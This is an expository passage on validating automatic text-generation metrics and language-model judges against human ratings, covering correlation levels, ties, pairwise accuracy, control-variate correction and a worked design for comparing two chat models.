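r(system) = corr over i of (h̄ᵢ, m̄ᵢ), where h̄ᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ hᵢⱼ and m̄ᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ mᵢⱼ

Here "corr" can be Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. Response-level correlation compares the scores of single replies, and Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe three ways to group them:

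- pooled: corr over all K × J replies
- by prompt: (1/J) Σⱼ corr over i of (hᵢⱼ, mᵢⱼ)
- by system: (1/K) Σᵢ corr over j of (hᵢⱼ, mᵢⱼ)

The results can be completely different. In this invented example, each cell gives the human rating and then the metric's score.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 50 | 4, 60 | 3, 70 | 4, 60 |
| B | 4, 40 | 3, 50 | 2, 60 | 3, 50 |
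| C | 3, 30 | 2, 40 | 1, 50 | 2, 40 |

The metric orders the three systems correctly, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within each system, it orders the replies backwards, so the correlation by system is −1. The pooled correlation is 0. Grouping by prompt gives 1, because A's reply to each prompt is the best on both scales. The order within each system could be reversed if the later prompts are harder, which makes the replies worse, but also need longer replies, which get higher metric scores. Such a metric would work for choosing a system but not for finding the bad replies in one chatbot's log.

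Real metrics show a milder version of this. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers check answers to questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. ROUGE-L scores agreed well with human judgements of whole systems, but for single answers from one of the systems the correlation was only 0.31. Of the 1,100 different answers that people judged correct, 74% scored below 0.5. One correct definition of "onomatopoeia" scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference. A developer could therefore improve many answers without raising the score.

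That good system-level agreement came from four systems and the reference answers, which is very little evidence. If a metric is unrelated to quality and the scores are normally distributed, then with four systems every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of getting 0.8 or more is one in ten with four systems and about one in twenty with five. Researchers often test dozens of metrics at once, so a few are bound to correlate highly by chance.

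*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examines results from the 2019 competition for translation metrics. BLEU's correlation with human scores was +1 for the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth, though the two groups share three systems. The paper also shows that one or two very bad systems can inflate a metric's correlation. Over all 22 English–German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores. Without two outliers, the correlation was −0.01, so nearly all the apparent agreement came from low scores for systems that were too bad to be chosen anyway. BLEU's correlation fell less, from 0.97 to 0.81.

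### Choosing between two systems

Developers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, and pairwise accuracy measures this directly:

accuracy = (pairs of systems that the metric and people put in the same order) / (all pairs of systems)

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used pairwise accuracy to compare metrics on 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 translation systems. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Without ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so a metric with a Kendall's τ of 0.6 ranks 80% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

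The correlation between metric scores and human judgements depends heavily on which pairs of systems are included. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at 16 summarisation systems of very mixed quality. BERTScore's τ was 0.77 over all pairs, but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores. For systems less than half a point apart on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-1's τ was 0.08. Half a point was the average improvement that new papers reported, so ROUGE-1 was close to useless for the decisions researchers were making with it. This evidence is thin, though, because only about 24 of the 120 possible pairs were within half a point. A τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 agreed with human judgement on roughly 13 of them and disagreed on 11.

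Some of those errors may also belong to the people. Suppose that one system is truly better by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 25. If people rate 100 outputs from each system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

25 × √(2/100) ≈ 3.5

so the study picks the better system only about 61% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need about 3,400 ratings per system.

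Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe human ratings as unbiased but highly variable, and metrics as biased but much less variable. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BLEU contradicted the human result 14% of the time and BERTScore 10%, and bias accounted for most of the error in both. For summaries, ROUGE contradicted the human result on 30% of pairs. Even so, translation metrics can be more accurate than a human study if the study is small or the systems are close in quality. Both metrics and people are least reliable when comparing similar systems, so 100 ratings may not be enough to show which one is better.

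Ties are rare between system averages but common between single outputs. When experts marked errors in English–German translations, 53% of the pairs that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag examined had equal scores, usually because neither translation had any errors. In their example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks one translation above the other in six pairs that people scored equally. Versions of Kendall's τ that leave out human ties nevertheless give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

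Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore count a pair as correct if the metric orders it as people do, or if the metric and people both give a tie. The first metric then scores 14/15, or 0.93, and the second 9/15, or 0.60. This could be unfair to metrics with fine-grained scores, which almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore add tie calibration, which treats any difference below some threshold as a tie and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. If a gap of 1 counts as a tie, the second metric rises to 10/15.

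The rule also stops a metric from raising its correlation by producing ties. When a metric gives all the translations of a sentence the same score, the usual correlation is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. The researchers rounded a metric's scores into a few broad bands, which removed many of the hard sentences and raised its correlation by a large margin. Language-model judges that give whole marks from 1 to 5 produce many ties, so anyone who compares them with other metrics needs to know how the calculation treated ties.

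### Correcting a metric with human ratings

A biased metric can still make a human study more precise. Suppose a metric gives a chatbot's 2,000 replies an average score of 3.6 out of 5. People rate a random 100 of them at 3.2 on average, while the metric's average for the same 100 is 3.5, which is 0.3 too high. Subtracting that error from the metric's average for all 2,000 gives 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3.

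The same sum can be written as 3.2 + (3.6 − 3.5). According to the metric, the 100 rated replies happened to be slightly worse than usual, so the human average goes up a little. With a weight λ on the adjustment, the estimate is

ĥ = h̄(rated) + λ [m̄(all) − m̄(rated)]

Statisticians call m a control variate. The rated replies are a random sample, so on average their mean metric score equals that of the whole set, and the bracket averages 0. For any fixed λ, the estimate is therefore unbiased even if the metric is very poor.

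What a good metric adds is precision. If far more replies have metric scores than ratings, m̄(all) is practically constant. With n ratings, the variance of the estimate is then

Var(ĥ) = (1/n) [σₕ² − 2λ cov(h, m) + λ² σₘ²]

This is smallest when λ = cov(h, m)/σₘ². Substituting that value gives

Var(ĥ) = (σₕ²/n) (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between ratings and metric scores over single replies. Ratings alone have a variance of σₕ²/n, so the metric saves a share ρ² of the ratings at equal precision. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of them, and 0.9 saves 81%. A correlation of 0.36, the size of the best one that Liu and colleagues found on Twitter, saves about 13%.

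Those savings assume that ρ describes agreement with the ratings the study will actually use. Liu and colleagues averaged over about two dozen judges, which removes most of the noise. Chaganty and colleagues separate real differences between replies, with variance σ_f², from the noise of a single judge, σₐ². A metric can predict only the real differences, so

Var(ĥ) = (1/n) [σ_f² (1 − ρ²) + σₐ²]

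where ρ is now the correlation with the opinion of an unlimited number of judges. If the noise is as large as the real differences, every saving is halved, and even a perfect metric saves only 50%.

Crowdworkers' ratings of the overall quality of news summaries were this noisy. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgements of summaries and MS MARCO answers, and tried the method with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a comparison of sentence vectors, which cut costs by 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a lower variance, so a better formula would require further assumptions.

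Less noisy ratings would help, but a better metric would help more. With noise-free ratings, the existing metrics would have saved roughly 30% to 41%. With the actual ratings, a metric equal to the judges' average score for each text would have saved 58% to 86%. That overstates what a perfect metric could do, because the average contains some of the same noise as the ratings. Asking crowdworkers to correct a summary and counting their changes, instead of asking for a score, cut the noise relative to real differences by about two thirds. But it cost $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15, and how much correction a text needs differs slightly from how good people think it is.

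### How much current metrics save

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, is a general form of this correction. In August 2026, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied it to the difference between two translation systems. For each source text, let dₕ be the difference between the two systems' human scores and dₘ the difference between their metric scores. If people rate L texts and only the metric scores another U, the estimate is

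d̂ = d̄ₕ(rated) + λ [d̄ₘ(unrated) − d̄ₘ(rated)]

With the best λ, the variance falls by the fraction

[U / (L + U)] × ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between dₕ and dₘ. With 100 rated texts and 800 unrated ones, the saving is 8/9 of ρ². The researchers computed ρ² for every pair of systems in six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, and averaged it. The table shows the metric that saved most on each dataset, and BLEU. The correlations are system-level Pearson coefficients.

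| Translation | Best metric | Its correlation | Its saving | BLEU's correlation | BLEU's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MetricX | 0.94 | 15.5% | 0.69 | 1.3% |
| English–Russian | MetricX | 0.95 | 13.5% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% | 0.66 | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% | 0.76 | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 10.1% | 0.94 | 1.6% |
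| Czech–Ukrainian | MetricX | 0.92 | 12.4% | 0.90 | 4.3% |

A metric with a system-level correlation of 0.99 can save as little as a tenth of the human ratings. BLEU, with a correlation of 0.94 on Japanese–English, would save only 16 ratings in a thousand. The saving depends on how accurately the metric measures the difference in quality between two translations of each text, and averaging over a whole test set hides errors in those individual comparisons.

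Metric scores are unreliable on their own, even though combining them with human ratings brings only modest savings. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi built 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, the intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from ratings alone.

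The method needs care with small samples because λ is estimated from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated texts, a standard test wrongly found a difference up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see what chance would produce. Rating both systems on the same texts also helps. Using different texts for each system raised the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

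These results all come from translation, and the savings in chat could be larger or smaller. Other researchers have extended the approach to win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths, which suits the pairwise studies common in chat.

### The ceiling on combined metrics

Single metrics agree only moderately with people, so Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether many metrics together would do better. They used nine datasets of dialogue, summaries, translations and image descriptions, with 270,000 scores in total, and trained a model to predict human ratings from all the available metrics together. On ratings the model hadn't seen, Kendall's τ between its predictions and the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.4, and it had improved little as new metrics came out.

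The metrics were too much alike to complement one another. Two metrics put 20% of system pairs in opposite orders on average, while a metric and a human criterion did so for 35%. If k metrics each have a Pearson correlation of c with people and of b with one another, their average has a correlation with people of

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)b)

If each metric has a correlation of c = 0.45 with human judgement and b = 0.8 with every other metric (illustrative figures), the correlation between their average and human judgement can never exceed 0.45/√0.8, or about 0.50, however many metrics are added. If the metrics were uncorrelated with one another, four would be enough to reach 0.90. Colombo and colleagues therefore recommend that designers of new metrics aim for scores that differ from those of existing metrics as well as agree with human judgement.

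Human ratings of one quality predicted human ratings of another better than all the metrics combined did. The researchers suggest this is because good systems tend to do well on every quality. But a judge's general impression may also affect every rating, in which case the human ratings set too high a standard for the metrics.

The ceiling applies to the metrics in the study, mainly BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and similar metrics. Language-model judges have since exceeded it. GPT-4o, for example, reached a τ of 0.62 for overall quality on Topical-Chat, one of the study's datasets. A τ of 0.4 can still be useful for correcting a human study. If scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.59, which would reduce the number of human ratings needed by up to a third.

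### A design for comparing two chat models

Suppose a developer wants to know whether chat model A or chat model B is better for general use. The developer draws 4,400 prompts at random from real conversations. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Both models answer every prompt with the settings that users will get, which stay the same throughout the study.

Judges compare model A's and model B's replies to 400 of the prompts, chosen at random. The replies appear in random order, and the judges don't know which model wrote which. One group answers "Which reply has more to do with what the person wrote?" and another answers "Which reply gives the person more of what they asked for?" The groups are separate so that no judge can repeat one general preference for both questions. A choice of A counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a choice of B as −1, so the average is A's lead over B. For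 100 of the prompts, a second judge also answers each question, which shows how much judges disagree.

A language-model judge then answers the same two questions about all 4,400 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The 400 human answers are used to validate the judge separately for each question. Suppose its choices correlate with people's at 0.6 for informativeness and 0.3 for relevance. Using the judge would then reduce the number of human ratings needed by 33% for informativeness, but by only 8% for relevance.

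Researchers often use human ratings only for this kind of check. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, had 20 language models fill gaps in stories and news articles, and used GPT-4.1 mini to score the results for five qualities, including informativeness. Two people also scored 300 of the texts, and the judge's informativeness scores had a correlation of 0.58 with each person's. That is good evidence that the judge's scores are meaningful. But 300 texts are only about 15 per model, far too few to find out whether the judge favours a particular model, and the paper ranks the models by the judge's uncorrected scores.

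The developer applies the correction instead. On informativeness, A's lead among the 400 human answers is 0.10. The language-model judge gives A a lead of 0.20 on those prompts and 0.24 on the other 4,000. If people's choices and the judge's have the same spread, the best λ is 0.6/(1 + 400/4,000), or about 0.55, and the corrected lead is

0.10 + 0.55 × (0.24 − 0.20) ≈ 0.12

With a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% intervals are:

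| Evidence | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Language-model judge alone | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.26 |
| People and judge combined | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

The interval based on the judge alone is the narrowest, but it is probably wrong because the judge favours A more strongly than people do. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 590 human answers.

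None of these comparisons can detect repetition, so the developer also picks 300 prompts for which varied answers would be welcome, such as requests for names or stories, and sends each prompt to each model ten times. A program groups replies that say the same thing and counts the groups. To check the program, people judge whether the two replies in each pair say the same thing, using a few hundred pairs from each model. If the program misses more repetition in one model than in the other, the comparison is biased, even if the program is accurate overall. People also mark which replies in a random sample are acceptable, because nonsense would increase the number of groups.

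The developer can then state one claim for each quality:

| Quality | Result (95% interval) | Claim | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A's lead is −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.05) | Any difference is probably small | Whether the models are equal |
| Informativeness | A's lead is 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | Judges more often find that A gives people more of what they asked for | Whether the extra information is true, or new to the person who asked |
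| Diversity per prompt | B gives 4.2 different replies in ten and A gives 3.0 (difference 0.9 to 1.5) | B repeats itself less on open-ended prompts | Whether users notice or want the extra variety |

Combining these results into a single score would mean deciding how much informativeness one more distinct reply is worth. Someone who asks a question once is unaffected by A's repetition, but a teacher whose whole class asks for story ideas might prefer B.

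The human answers can't be reused for the next version of either model. Chaganty and colleagues describe a series of summarisation contests in which developers tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human summaries, but human ratings hardly improved. An automatic judge that was accurate about the current versions of A and B may be wrong about a model trained to score well with it, and only new human ratings would reveal the error.
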